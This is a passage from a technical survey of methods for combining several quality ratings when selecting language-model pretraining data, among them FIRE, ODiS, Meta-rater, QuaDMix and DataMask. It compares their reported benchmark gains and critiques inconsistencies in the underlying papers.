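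If the best documents for educational value win 80% of their comparisons and the best for writing style win 60%, they get aligned ratings of 0.8 and 0.6. FIRE then combines the criteria with the formula

I(*i*) = Σ_j γ_j · o_j · A_j(*i*)

Here A_j(*i*) is document *i*'s aligned rating on criterion *j*. The reliability γ_j is the win rate of that criterion's top interval, and the orthogonality o_j is lower for a criterion that mostly repeats the others. To calculate it, Xu and colleagues start with the correlation *r* between each pair of ratings:

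O = 3/2 − |*r*| − 2^(−*r*²)

O equals ½ for uncorrelated ratings and 0 for perfectly correlated ones. The method adds up each criterion's values of O with all the others. It then recalculates these totals 50 times, each time weighting every value by the other criterion's latest total. Google's PageRank similarly ranks web pages by giving more weight to links from important pages.

If criteria A, B and C are equally reliable, but A and B correlate at 0.8 and C correlates with neither, a plain average gives A and B together twice the weight of C, although A and B measure nearly the same thing. FIRE reduces this double counting by giving C about 1.36 times the weight of A or B, but A and B together still have about 1.5 times the weight of C.

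Xu and colleagues tested FIRE with QuRating's four criteria. For each rule, they trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on the 20 billion SlimPajama tokens with the highest ratings under that rule.

| Selection | Average over eight benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Random | 47.5 |
| Best single criterion (facts and trivia) | 48.1 |
| Plain average of the four ratings | 47.1 |
| Top selections for each criterion, merged | 47.7 |
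| One prompt covering all four criteria | 47.8 |
| Highest of the four aligned ratings | 47.9 |
| FIRE, two criteria | 48.4 |
| FIRE, three criteria | 49.6 |
| FIRE, four criteria | 50.0 |
| FIRE, progressive version | 50.4 |

The plain average did worse than random selection, while FIRE gained 2.5 points from the same four ratings. So ratings that do poorly when combined one way can still be useful when combined another way. Even writing style, which did no better than random selection on its own, seemed to help when added to required expertise, raising the score from 47.7 to 48.7.

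Removing the alignment step lowered FIRE's score by 3.3 points, removing orthogonality lowered it by 2, and removing reliability lowered it by only 0.2. Alignment puts the ratings on one scale, but it also adds new information because GPT-4o judges the text's overall usefulness. Alignment can't fully explain FIRE's success, however, because taking the highest aligned rating scored only 47.9.

The result has weaknesses. The two ARC sets account for about three-quarters of FIRE's gain over random selection, and its PIQA score fell from 63.5 to 59.7. The single criteria were also unusually weak baselines. Selecting by educational value gained 0.1 points over random selection here, compared with 1.8 in QuRating's own tests. With a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 200 billion tokens, FIRE scored 55.7 and random selection 54.1, but Xu and colleagues didn't compare FIRE with a single criterion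 at that size.

The progressive version allows for correlations that change with quality. It discards the lowest-rated 40% of the pool, recalculates the weights separately for different parts of the remaining text, and repeats this until only the required amount is left. Its 0.4-point gain is too small to be sure that this helps.

Chen and colleagues avoided the problem of scale by merging several English raters with the Bradley–Terry model. A pairwise comparison depends only on which text a rater scores higher, so it doesn't matter if one rater's scores run from 0 to 5 and another's from 0 to 1. Chen and colleagues report better results than QuRating, Ask-LLM and DCLM with models of 1.2 and 7 billion parameters. Sabolčec and colleagues could not compare their method with this one because Chen's code, data and rater are not public.

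FIRE's reasoning also suggests adding a different kind of rating rather than more judgments from the same annotator. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) combined FineWeb-Edu's rater with a measure of which neurons a text activates in a language model. The combined ranking improved results by an average of 1.8% over FineWeb-Edu's rater alone. It scored 35.4% on the harder ARC set, compared with 34.7% for the better of the two signals alone.

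*Hubs or Fringes* (2026) combines DCLM's score with a page's centrality in the network of web links. The method converts each score *s* to exp(*s* − *s*_max), then either adds or multiplies the results. Multiplying ranks documents exactly as adding the original scores would, because exp(*a*) · exp(*b*) = exp(*a* + *b*). Adding the converted scores makes it easier for one very high score to make up for a low one, because the exponential grows faster at higher scores.

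### ODiS: the best documents on each component

After combining several ratings into one score, researchers still have to choose how far down the ranking to select documents. He et al. compared selections from Nemotron-CC ranging from the top-scored 100 billion tokens to the top-scored 900 billion, training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens from each. The smallest selection, which had the highest scores, gave the worst results. They attribute this to a lack of variety, since the top-scored documents were also more similar to one another.

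Xu and colleagues found the opposite with FIRE, where top-k selection beat sampling with a temperature. They suggest that FIRE's top documents are already varied. They also selected less strictly, keeping about 3% of SlimPajama, whereas 100 billion tokens is under 2% of Nemotron-CC.

He and colleagues' method, ODiS, keeps the top documents but selects them along several directions:

1. One of OpenAI's GPT models scores a sample of documents from 0 to 5 on 11 criteria.
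2. Principal component analysis turns the 11 ratings into new scores, called components, that have no correlation with one another. The first component captures as much of the variation between documents as possible, the second as much as possible of what remains, and so on.
3. For each of the first four components, a small language model, RoBERTa, learns to predict the score from the text and then rates the whole pool.
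4. The training set combines the highest-rated documents on each component, with a quarter of the token budget for each.

With two ratings, *a* and *b*, that have equal spread and a correlation of 0.5, the components are

*c*₁ = (*a* + *b*) / √2 and *c*₂ = (*a* − *b*) / √2

The first component accounts for 75% of the variation and works like an average. A document with a high *c*₂ is strong on *a* and weak on *b*, which makes it unusual but not necessarily good. The sign of a component is also arbitrary, because (*b* − *a*) / √2 would be an equally valid second component. Selecting on later components therefore adds variety more reliably than quality. He and colleagues found that their first component mostly followed knowledge and difficulty, and they warn against giving any component a single meaning.

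Some of the averages printed in their paper don't match the scores on the five benchmarks.

| Selection | Printed average | Average of the five scores |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.2 | 63.2 |
| Top 100 billion tokens by average of the four components | 58.6 | 60.0 |
| Sample from the top 700 billion tokens by the same average | 63.7 | 62.3 |
| ODiS | 66.0 | 66.3 |

ODiS comes first in both columns. However, the error changes the conclusion for the sample from the top 700 billion tokens, which beats random selection in the printed figures but loses to it on the benchmark scores. The Social IQA column also seems to have the wrong label. Its scores range from 72% to 88%, while the much larger Llama 3.1 8B scored 48.3% on Social IQA in Su and colleagues' tests. The figures would be more plausible for SciQ, an easier set of science questions.

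Adding components raised the score from 57.1 with the first component alone, well below random selection, to 61.7 with two, 62.6 with three and 65.6 with four. Five components also scored 65.6, and six scored 66.5. The small differences beyond four components may be chance, because the four-component run scored 0.7 points lower than ODiS in the table above, which has the same set-up.

The paper's two descriptions of step 4 also conflict. The algorithm takes the union of the top documents on each component, but the text describes a joint threshold, where a document must be above the cut-off on every component. He and colleagues must have used the union. Each component supplies 25 billion tokens, about 0.4% of Nemotron-CC, so if the components were independent, a joint threshold on all four would leave fewer than 2,000 tokens. The reported overlap of about 2% between the four selections also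 only makes sense for a union.

The main ODiS results don't include a union of the top documents on the original 11 criteria, which would have shown whether the components were necessary. The closest evidence comes from QuRating's mix of criteria and the merged selections in Xu and colleagues' test, both of which did worse than the best single criterion. Those tests used only four criteria and different pools, so something other than the components may explain ODiS's better result.

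## Learning the weights from small training runs

FIRE and ODiS base their methods of combining ratings on GPT-4o's judgments and the correlations between ratings. Their developers trained models only afterwards, to check the result. A more direct approach is to select text with many different weightings, train a model on each selection and keep the weighting that produces the best model.

With 25 ratings and only three possible weights for each, trying every weighting would take 3²⁵, or about 847 billion, training runs. Researchers instead train a few hundred or a few thousand proxy models, which are tiny and take little compute to train, and fit a regression that predicts how the untried weightings would perform. The idea comes from RegMix, a method for deciding how much text to take from each source.

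### Meta-rater's search

For Meta-rater, Zhuang and colleagues gave every document in SlimPajama 25 scores. Eleven are simple statistics, such as the number of words or the share of capital letters. Three are DSIR scores for similarity to books, Wikipedia and mathematical text. The other 11 are ratings from small models: QuRating's four criteria, FineWeb-Edu's educational value, advertising and fluency ratings from an earlier project, and four new criteria.

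The search for the weights has six steps.

1. Draw a random weight *w* for each score.
2. Calculate each document's combined rating, *w*₁*q*₁ + *w*₂*q*₂ + … + *w*₂₅*q*₂₅, where the *q* values are its scores, and select the documents with the highest results.
3. Train a proxy model with 18 million parameters on 0.5 billion tokens of the selected text, and record its validation loss.
4. Repeat the first three steps 256 times, with new random weights each time.
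5. Fit a regression that predicts the loss from the weights. Zhuang and colleagues used LightGBM, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees.
6. Generate a large number of new weightings, predict the loss for each and average the best few.

Zhuang and colleagues report that the proxies took 0.7% as much computation as the main 1.3-billion-parameter model. But tiny models use chips inefficiently. Running 256 proxies one after another, at the reported 0.1 hours each, would take about 26 hours, while the main model took 14.

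### The four new criteria

Llama 3.3 70B, the annotator model, scored documents from 0 to 5 on each new criterion, with prompts much like FineWeb-Edu's.

| Criterion | What the annotator judges | What earns a 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Professionalism | How much expertise a reader needs | Advanced research papers, complex manuals, patents |
| Readability | How clear and coherent the text is | Simple language that still conveys fine distinctions |
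| Reasoning | How many connected steps the argument has, and how deep the analysis goes | Complex analysis that draws on several fields |
| Cleanliness | Whether the page has complete sentences and proper formatting, without links or advertisements | No faults |

Some of the reasoning scores look wrong. Among the published examples, a jazz album review has a 5, a news report about a student killed while train hopping has a 4, and an announcement of a concert hall's first shows has a 3, though the excerpts contain hardly any reasoning. The rater probably learned such mistakes too, because it reproduces the annotator's scores well, with an F1 of 90% for this criterion.

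### Did the learned weights help?

Zhuang and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 30 billion tokens from each selection and tested it on eight tasks. The last column of the table leaves out RACE, a set of reading-comprehension questions from school English exams.

| Selection | Average over eight tasks | Average without RACE |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 43.78 | 45.68 |
| Random, twice as many tokens | 45.70 | 47.87 |
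| Plain mean of 25 scores | 44.65 | 46.54 |
| QuRating's writing style | 45.83 | 48.81 |
| QuRating's educational value | 46.16 | 49.25 |
| Meta-rater, four new criteria | 46.35 | 48.60 |
| Meta-rater, 11 model ratings | 46.60 | 48.73 |
| Meta-rater, all 25 scores | 47.01 | 49.28 |

Meta-rater with all 25 scores has the best average, 0.85 points ahead of educational value alone. Almost all of that lead comes from RACE. The seven models trained on text chosen by QuRating, DSIR or perplexity scored between 24% and 27% on RACE, about what guessing would give, while every other model scored close to 30% or higher. Those selections may have hurt reading comprehension, or something may have differed in the evaluation. On the other seven tasks, educational value alone did about as well as all 25 scores with learned weights.

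Meta-rater did clearly better than the fixed rules. With the four new criteria, it scored 46.35, compared with 45.17 for an intersection and 44.13 for a plain mean. Its performance depends on having enough proxies. With 128 proxies instead of 256, the 25-score version averaged 45.92, less than educational value alone, while with 512 it reached 47.28.

Meta-rater also improved larger models. At 3.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, it averaged 54.71 and random selection 52.98. At 7.2 billion parameters and 150 billion tokens, the scores were 55.24 and 52.12. The second gain is harder to trust because the larger random-selection model scored below the smaller one despite training on 50% more text, so something may have gone wrong in its training. Zhuang and colleagues didn't test selection by a single criterion at either size. They did with a 407-million-parameter model, where Meta-rater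 scored 36.37 and educational value 36.30.

### What a small weight means

If the 25 scores were weighted equally, each would get 4%. QuRating's educational value got the most weight, 5.64%, and FineWeb-Edu's rating got 4.93%. Of the new criteria, reasoning got 4.44%, professionalism 4.05%, readability 3.93% and cleanliness 1.17%. Writing style got the least, 0.05%.

Zhuang and colleagues say this agrees with QuRating's finding that text selected for writing style did no better than random selection. But in their own experiment, selecting for writing style alone beat random selection by 2.05 points, a larger gain than from selecting by FineWeb-Edu's rating.

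The two results are compatible, because a weight measures what a rating adds when the others are already there. Suppose a developer wants to predict how useful a document is for training from educational value (E) and writing style (S), both scaled to the same spread. In an ordinary linear regression, the best weight for writing style is

*w*_S = (ρ_S − *r*ρ_E) / (1 − *r*²)

Here ρ_S and ρ_E are the two ratings' correlations with usefulness, and *r* is their correlation with each other. If ρ_S is 0.3, ρ_E is 0.5 and *r* is 0.6, then *w*_S is zero. Selecting for writing style would still find better documents than random selection, but a developer who already knows the educational value learns nothing more from the style rating. Writing style can still be useful when combined with a different rating. In the FIRE experiments, adding it to required expertise seemed to help.

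Overlap between scores can also make a measurement look less important than it is, by splitting its weight among them. The three DSIR scores correlate with one another at more than 0.95, so they are almost one measurement, and together they have 13.3% of the weight.

The learned weights are also close to equal, with all but three between 3.7% and 5.6%. If the 25 scores were uncorrelated and had the same spread, the ratings produced by these weights would correlate at about 0.95 with a plain mean. The two methods should then select much the same text, yet their benchmark averages differ by 2.4 points. The weights alone are unlikely to explain this gap, which could be due to chance or to a difference in how the scores were scaled.

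### QuaDMix: separate weights for each subject

Meta-rater uses the same weights for every subject and keeps each source's share of the training set fixed. Liu, Zhou and colleagues at ByteDance (2025) let the weights and the amount of text vary by subject in *QuaDMix*. They sorted the web pages in RefinedWeb into 26 subjects, or domains, and rated every page with Ask-LLM, FineWeb-Edu's rater and DCLM's classifier.

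For each domain, QuaDMix combines the three ratings with that domain's own weights and ranks the pages. The rank *r* runs from 0 for the best page to 1 for the worst, and a sampling curve turns it into the number of times a page should enter the training set:

S(*r*) = (2 / (1 + e^(−λ(ω − *r*))))^η + ε if *r* ≤ ω, and S(*r*) = ε otherwise

ω is the cut-off, λ sets how quickly the curve falls, η sets how much more often the best pages appear, and ε lets in a few pages from below the cut-off. With λ = 100, ω = 0.05, η = 1 and a negligible ε, the best page has a value of 1.99, a page at the 3% mark 1.76 and a page at the 5% mark 1. A page with a value of 1.76 enters once and has a 76% chance of entering a second time.

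Each domain therefore has three weights and four curve settings, for a total of 182 parameters across the 26 domains. To fit them, Liu and colleagues trained 3,000 proxy models on 1 billion tokens each, used LightGBM to predict the loss for 100,000 new settings, and averaged the ten best. Each proxy took about an hour on an H100 chip, so together they took about 3,000 chip-hours. The final model, which had 530 million parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens, took only roughly 2,300. The search makes more sense for a developer who will use the settings to train a much larger model.

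| Selection | Tokens selected | Average over nine tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 500 billion | 32.3 |
| DCLM's classifier | 30 billion | 36.7 |
| FineWeb-Edu's rater | 30 billion | 37.4 |
| Simple mix of the three filters' selections | 74 billion | 36.0 |
| QuaDMix, looser cut-off | 90 billion | 36.8 |
| QuaDMix, tuned on OpenHermes | 30 billion | 39.0 |
| QuaDMix, tuned on benchmark training sets | 30 billion | 39.5 |

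QuaDMix beat the simple mix by 3 points, but the simple mix contained more than twice as much text and so included lower-rated pages. When Liu and colleagues loosened QuaDMix's cut-off to let in 90 billion tokens, its lead shrank to 0.8 points. Most of the original lead therefore seems to come from stricter selection rather than from the learned weights.

QuaDMix's comparison of different sets of ratings is more informative, because the amount of selected text stays at 30 billion tokens. With only FineWeb-Edu's rating, the learned sampling curves gave an average score of 37.4, the same as plain top-k selection. With only DCLM's score, they gave 37.3, up from 36.7. With both ratings, the average rose to 38.7. Reading comprehension, common sense and knowledge all improved over either rating alone, although the mathematics score was 9.6, compared with 12.2 for DCLM's score alone. Adding Ask-LLM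 raised the average to 39.0. So most of QuaDMix's advantage comes from combining two ratings that choose different pages, and adjusting the balance of subjects did little on its own. Each figure comes from a single model, but this is better evidence for combining ratings than Meta-rater's narrow lead over educational value.

*Olmo 3* uses small training runs to set each topic's share of the data, then a separate step to repeat highly rated pages more often within a source. In tests with 1-billion-parameter models, repeating pages according to their rating worked better than keeping every page above a cut-off and treating them equally.

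### DataMask: quality and variety in one objective

QuaDMix controls variety only through its 26 domains, so it could still pick thousands of nearly identical pages about diabetes. Fan, Xian and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Selection for Large-Scale Pre-Training Data via Policy Gradient-based Mask Learning*, also from ByteDance, measured variety directly. Their method, DataMask, looks for the set of pages U that maximises

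*f*(U) = λ · quality(U) + (1 − λ) · diversity(U)

Quality is the average of three added ratings: DCLM's score, FineWeb-Edu's rating and similarity to the pages that Wikipedia cites. Diversity is higher when the pages' embeddings are less similar to one another on average. The λ here balances quality and diversity and is unrelated to the λ in QuaDMix's curve.

A developer can't maximise this by ranking pages, because a page's contribution to diversity depends on what else is in the set. The usual solution is a greedy search, which adds one page at a time. With one measure of diversity, that took 78 hours for just 100,000 pages. DataMask borrows a technique from reinforcement learning instead:

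1. Give every page a number that determines its chance of selection.
2. Draw 128 different sets of pages and calculate *f* for each.
3. Raise the chances of pages in sets that did better than the average of the 128, and lower the chances of pages in sets that did worse.
4. Repeat this about 10,000 times.

This cuts the search time by 98.9%. Fan and colleagues also discarded the lowest-rated 40% to 50% of pages first, because the diversity measure otherwise selected some very bad ones.

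Their dataset, FineWeb-Mask, contains about 10% of FineWeb. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 400 billion tokens of it averaged 48.1 on 12 tasks, compared with 44.9 for unfiltered FineWeb, 46.8 for FineWeb-Edu and 47.2 for the best alternative. With a 7-billion-parameter model that uses only 680 million parameters per token, the lead over the best alternative fell to 0.4 points. Selecting for variety alone, by removing pages with similar meanings regardless of quality, lowered the smaller model's average to 43.8, below the score for unfiltered FineWeb.

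DataMask weights its three quality ratings equally instead of learning the weights from proxy models. Its search maximises a formula without training any language model. Fan and colleagues set λ, which balances quality against diversity, to 0.5 after training 1.5-billion-parameter models at several values. With λ = 1, which leaves only the quality ratings, DataMask still beat FineWeb-Edu but did worse than when it included diversity.

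### The validation set defines quality

With QuRating or FineWeb-Edu, a developer decides that educational value matters and selects for it. In Meta-rater and QuaDMix, educational value is only one feature, or input to a prediction, and loss on the validation set determines how much it counts. Features can include simple measures, such as the share of capital letters on a page, as well as Llama's ratings.

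Learning the weights therefore means choosing a validation set instead of a criterion, and it is easy to choose a bad one. In QuRating's experiments, selecting for writing style and selecting for educational value gave almost the same perplexity on ordinary held-out text. Minimising loss on that text would therefore not have favoured educational value, even though it was the better criterion for benchmarks.

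Liu and colleagues used OpenHermes, a collection of chatbot instructions and answers, as one validation set. DCLM's classifier was trained on the same collection, which probably gave it an advantage as a feature. But it also received the most weight when they switched to training questions from HellaSwag, MMLU, TriviaQA and the two ARC sets. With those questions, QuaDMix selected more pages about health and science and fewer about sport and computers. This is close to benchmark-targeted ranking, except that QuaDMix can only adjust how it uses its three ratings and 26 domains. The gain was small, with TriviaQA rising from 21.6% to 22.8% and the average over all nine tasks rising by half a point.

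The best weights may also depend on the model. *Learning Multi-Indicator Weights for Data Selection* (2026) describes a similar search for fine-tuning data, with GSM8K's arithmetic problems as the target. The search gave one quality score based on a language model's judgment a weight of 0.965 for Llama 3 and 0.050 for Qwen2.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference might reflect what each model needs to learn, or it might be noise, since very different weights can work about equally well. For example, Zhuang and colleagues found several separate low points when they plotted their proxies' losses against the weights.

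### Can tiny models predict large ones?

These methods assume that text that suits a tiny model also suits a large one. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *DataDecide* on 25 training sets, including versions of C4, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM. They trained models of 14 sizes on each, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and checked how often the better of two datasets at a small size was also better at the largest. At 150 million parameters, this was true for about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Fitting curves through several small sizes and extrapolating was no more accurate.

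MMLU and ARC took far less computation to predict than HellaSwag, and Social IQA was difficult to predict at every size. QuaDMix also had trouble predicting HellaSwag. Its proxies predicted that tuning on benchmark questions would improve all five target benchmarks, but the HellaSwag score fell slightly, from 56.5% to 56.1%. The choice of measure also affected prediction. When Magnusson and colleagues recorded the probability of the correct answer instead of counting correct answers, they could predict more than 80% of comparisons on MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag with 0.01% of the large model's computation.

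Meta-rater's proxies are much smaller than 150 million parameters. When Zhuang and colleagues repeated the search with 46-million-parameter proxies, 94.6% of the selected data stayed the same. This shows that two kinds of tiny model lead to similar selections, which is a weaker result than showing that either leads to similar selections to a large model.

Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, made that comparison for topic mixtures while choosing the training data for Olmo 3. They trained small models and 1-billion-parameter models on the same mixtures and compared the rankings. Proxies with at least 15 million parameters had a rank correlation of about 0.9 with the large models, compared with 0.73 for proxies with 1 million. QuaDMix's proxies have 1 million parameters, so their rankings may be less reliable, but reported sizes this small are ambiguous. Chen, Murray and colleagues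 found from RegMix's code that its "1M" model was closer to 15 million. In Meta-rater's 18-million-parameter proxy, about 16 million parameters belong to the tables that turn tokens into numbers and back, so the network in between has fewer than 2 million.

Even a good regression makes errors, and a search for the lowest predicted loss tends to pick settings where the prediction is too low. Chen, Murray and colleagues got better 1-billion-parameter models when they added a penalty for moving far from the pool's natural proportions, although the regression predicted that the penalty would make results worse. Averaging the best few candidates, as Meta-rater and QuaDMix do, also guards against this problem.

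The learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the model, can reverse a comparison as well. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained a 125-million-parameter model on DCLM's dataset and on a more strictly deduplicated version. DCLM's own version won at one common learning rate, and the stricter version won at a slightly higher one. They explain this by looking at a single training step, which changes the validation loss by approximately

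−η (*g*_val · *g*) + ½ η² (*g*ᵀ*Hg*)

where η is the learning rate, *g* and *g*_val are the slopes of the training and validation losses, and *H* is the curvature of the validation loss. The first term shows whether learning from the training text also helps with the validation text. The second grows with the square of the learning rate, so at ordinary rates it can outweigh a real difference between datasets.

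Wang and colleagues therefore recommend training proxies with a very low learning rate. They ranked 23 datasets with small models and compared the rankings with those from larger models, whose settings they tuned separately for each dataset. The rank correlation was below 0.75 at standard learning rates but could exceed 0.92 at rates below 10⁻⁴. Meta-rater's models had a reported rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, which is in this lower range and counts in favour of its proxies.

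In *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025), a different way of selecting data with proxies worked well for a 760-million-parameter model until the proxies used about four times less computation than the model. The gap was far larger in Meta-rater, whose proxies used roughly 4,500 times less computation than its 1.3-billion-parameter model, counting all parameters. How small a proxy can be depends on the task, since ranking a few broad mixtures is easier than estimating the effect of individual documents, but none of these tests of proxies went beyond models of about 1 billion parameters.

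This gap may distort the weights of some ratings more than others. A model with 18 million parameters, trained on 0.5 billion tokens, mostly learns common words and short phrases. It can't follow a long argument, so text with careful reasoning may lower its loss no more than ordinary clean prose. If such text helps only larger models, a search with tiny proxies would give the reasoning rating too little weight.

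## How the gains were measured, and what comparisons between the schemes show

Nearly every team tested its scheme on a different pool, with a different model and different benchmarks. The table gives the main experiment behind each scheme. Its counts of training tokens include repeats.

| Scheme | Pool | Parameters | Training tokens | Baseline | Selection rule | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
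| phi-1's filter | 35 billion tokens of Python | 350 million | 36,000 to 96,000 steps | Unfiltered code | Highest-rated sixth | HumanEval |
| QuRating | 260 billion tokens of SlimPajama | 1.3 billion | 30 billion | Uniform sampling | Weighted draw or top-k | 10 |
| FineWeb-Edu | FineWeb | 1.7 billion | 350 billion | FineWeb | Rating of 3 or higher | 8 |
| Ask-LLM | C4 | Up to 800 million | 524 billion | All of C4 | Top 10% to 80% | 111 |
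| TBDFiltering | FineWeb, C4, the Pile | Up to 4 billion | 172 billion | No filter | Whole clusters above a limit | 8 |
| DCLM | Crawl after rules and deduplication | 7 billion | 138 billion | No classifier | Top 10% | 22, plus MMLU |
| BETR | DCLM's pool after rules | 7 billion | 1.4 trillion | No further filter, DCLM's classifier | Top 10% | 10, plus 39 others |
| DataMan | 447 billion tokens of SlimPajama | 1.3 billion | 30 billion | Uniform sampling | Overall score of 5 | 10 |
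| Nemotron-CC | Common Crawl | 8 billion | 1 trillion | FineWeb-Edu, DCLM-Baseline | Highest of three ranks | 10 |
| GneissWeb | FineWeb | 1.4 billion | 35 billion | FineWeb | Classifiers and surface checks | 11 |
| FIRE | SlimPajama, 627 billion tokens | 1.3 billion | 20 billion | Random | Top-k on a combined rating | 8 |
| ODiS | Nemotron-CC | 1.5 billion | 100 billion | Random | Top documents on four components | 5 |
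| Meta-rater | SlimPajama, 627 billion tokens | 1.3 billion | 30 billion | Random | Top-k with learned weights | 8 |
| QuaDMix | RefinedWeb, 570 billion tokens | 530 million | 500 billion | Random | Learned curve for each subject | 9 |
| DataMask | FineWeb | 1.5 billion | 400 billion | FineWeb | Search for a good and varied set | 12 |

Gains in different rows can't be ranked against each other. Reruns are more informative. Several teams used an older rater as a baseline for their own method, which tested the same ratings under new conditions.

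### The same ratings in three papers

Zhuang et al. and Xu et al. both reran QuRating's rater on SlimPajama with 1.3-billion-parameter models, the size Wettig et al. used. Both also reran DSIR, which selects text that resembles a target. The table shows how far each selection's benchmark average was above or below that of random selection. All the QuRating results in it use top-k selection.

| Selection | QuRating paper | Meta-rater paper | FIRE paper |
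|---|---|---|---|
| Educational value | +1.8 | +2.4 | +0.1 |
| Facts and trivia | +0.9 | +2.3 | +0.6 |
| Required expertise | −1.0 | +1.5 | +0.2 |
| Writing style | −1.5 | +2.1 | 0.0 |
| DSIR, books | −1.1 | +0.7 | −2.8 |
| DSIR, Wikipedia | −2.0 | −0.6 | −3.9 |

Selecting text by the same writing-style ratings lowered results by 1.5 points in one paper and raised them by 2.1 in another. Educational value was the best criterion in two papers but produced almost no gain in the third.

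The choice between top-k selection and sampling doesn't explain the differences in gains. Wettig and colleagues gained 1.8 points with either method when they selected for educational value. The choice mattered more for their other criteria. For required expertise, sampling at temperature 2 turned a loss into a gain of 1.1 points. The strictness of selection doesn't explain the differences well either, because the largest and smallest gains came from similarly strict selections. Wettig and colleagues kept 11.5% of their pool, Zhuang and colleagues 4.8% and Xu and colleagues 3.2%.

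The Meta-rater and FIRE papers disagree about the gain from selecting for educational value, and their different benchmarks hide part of that disagreement. On the five tasks they share, which are both ARC sets, HellaSwag, SciQ (science questions) and WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to), the average gain was 4.4 points in the Meta-rater paper and 0.1 in the FIRE paper. The Meta-rater paper's overall gain is smaller than its five-task average because the score on RACE, the reading-comprehension test, fell by 5.8 points.

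FIRE's tests were less sensitive, which explains a little more. In FIRE, doubling the amount of randomly selected data raised the average score by 1.1 points, compared with 1.9 in the Meta-rater paper. FIRE's random-selection model scored 49.2% on WinoGrande, where guessing gives 50%, and 19.7% on LogiQA, where guessing gives 25%. A model that has learned too little can't show much benefit from better data. When Zhuang and colleagues trained a 178-million-parameter model on 3 billion tokens, selecting for educational value gave no gain over random selection. With 407 million parameters and 6 billion tokens, the gain was 1.6 points. But FIRE's models were larger and trained on more text, so they should have shown some gain.

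The most likely remaining cause is the mix of sources. The QuRating and Meta-rater experiments fixed the share of each source in SlimPajama. The FIRE paper describes no such rule, and without one a strict cut-off can replace much of one source with another. Changing the mix can affect scores as much as filtering does. Meta-rater's average score fell from 47.0 to 45.2 when all its text came from Common Crawl. Confirming this explanation would require rerunning FIRE's baselines with fixed shares.

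### FineWeb-Edu's rater on two pools

FineWeb-Edu's rater also produced very different gains in different studies. Liu and colleagues gained 5.1 points by training on roughly the top 5% of RefinedWeb, while Zhuang and colleagues gained 2.0 points on SlimPajama.

The rater probably had more bad text to remove from RefinedWeb, which relies on rules and deduplication, than from SlimPajama. SlimPajama derives from RedPajama, whose Common Crawl text, according to Penedo and colleagues, had already been filtered by a classifier that favoured pages resembling Wikipedia. About 21% of SlimPajama is not web text, and because each source's share was fixed, the rater could only choose within those sources. Ask-LLM fits the same pattern, gaining 3.2 points on RefinedWeb in the QuaDMix paper and 0.1 on SlimPajama in the FIRE paper.

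Liu and colleagues also trained a smaller model for much longer, making about 17 passes through 30 billion selected tokens. Their largest gain was 8.5 points, on a group of three tasks that includes both ARC sets, compared with 3.9 on common-sense tasks and 2.7 on knowledge tasks. A fair test of the pool would keep the model, budget and benchmarks the same.

Zhuang and colleagues' experiment also compares QuRating's educational rating directly with FineWeb-Edu's. QuRating averaged 46.2 and FineWeb-Edu 45.8. QuRating led by 3.6 points on the easier ARC set and 3.8 on HellaSwag, but trailed by 6.6 on RACE. On a different pool, the MuRating team found FineWeb-Edu's rater better. These results don't settle whether an annotator should compare pages or score them one at a time, especially since the two raters also differ in size and learned from different annotators.

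### FineWeb-Edu against DCLM

In *SmolLM2*, Ben Allal, Lozhkov and colleagues (2025) compared the two best-known filtered datasets while choosing data for a small open model from Hugging Face. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 350 billion tokens of each dataset, and on two mixtures.

| Benchmark | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM | 60% FineWeb-Edu, 40% DCLM | 40% FineWeb-Edu, 60% DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
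| MMLU | 37.5 | 35.5 | 37.0 | 36.5 |
| ARC | 57.5 | 53.5 | 56.0 | 53.2 |
| OpenBookQA | 41.9 | 40.8 | 41.9 | 39.0 |
| HellaSwag | 60.1 | 62.3 | 62.2 | 61.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 36.2 | 40.1 | 38.5 | 39.9 |
| PIQA | 76.2 | 76.9 | 76.4 | 75.7 |
| Average of the six | 51.6 | 51.5 | 52.0 | 51.0 |

FineWeb-Edu does better on tests of school knowledge and DCLM on tests of common sense. Their averages are practically equal, so adding another science or common-sense test could determine which one ranks higher.

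The mixture with 60% FineWeb-Edu keeps most of each dataset's strengths, and Ben Allal and colleagues chose it for SmolLM2. Its lead of 0.4 points over FineWeb-Edu alone is weak evidence that mixing improves quality. The other mixture scored below both of its ingredients on ARC, OpenBookQA and PIQA, which is hard to explain except by chance. A more certain advantage of mixing is that it provides more data, since the two datasets together contain 5.1 trillion tokens.

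In Nvidia's tests for Nemotron-CC, DCLM's dataset beat FineWeb-Edu on MMLU by more than 10 points, the opposite of the result here. But when Nvidia applied the two datasets' classifiers to its own pool of text, the resulting models were only 0.6 points apart on MMLU. Much of the difference therefore probably comes from earlier steps, such as text extraction and deduplication, rather than the classifiers.

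### How large a gap has to be

Few of these papers measured how much scores vary by chance. Penedo and colleagues averaged the scores of two models per selection, and the GneissWeb team published standard deviations across three models. Wettig, Zhuang, Xu, Liu and Ben Allal, each with colleagues, give a single score for each selection in their main comparisons, with no margin of error.

GneissWeb's figures allow a rough estimate of the margin. Pooled over its six rules, including no filter, the standard deviation of the average score is about 0.3 points. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of

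√(0.3² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.4

Two equally good selections would therefore differ by more than 0.8 points about one time in 20. The margin is probably wider for an average over fewer benchmarks, and much wider for a single benchmark.

Comparing many selections makes it more likely that the top score is partly luck. Zhuang and colleagues' main table has 19 rows. If 19 equally good selections were each run once, the best would beat the average by about half a point by chance. Meta-rater's 0.85-point lead over educational value is about as large as chance could plausibly produce, even before considering the odd RACE scores.

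FineWeb's own tests show how unreliable small differences in scores can be. The average scores for Penedo and colleagues' 16 candidate rules all fell between 42.0 and 42.9. A rule against pages with short lines scored 42.1, while a version that removed half as much text scored 42.9, the highest result. Removing the additional text may have done harm, but chance explains the difference at least as well.

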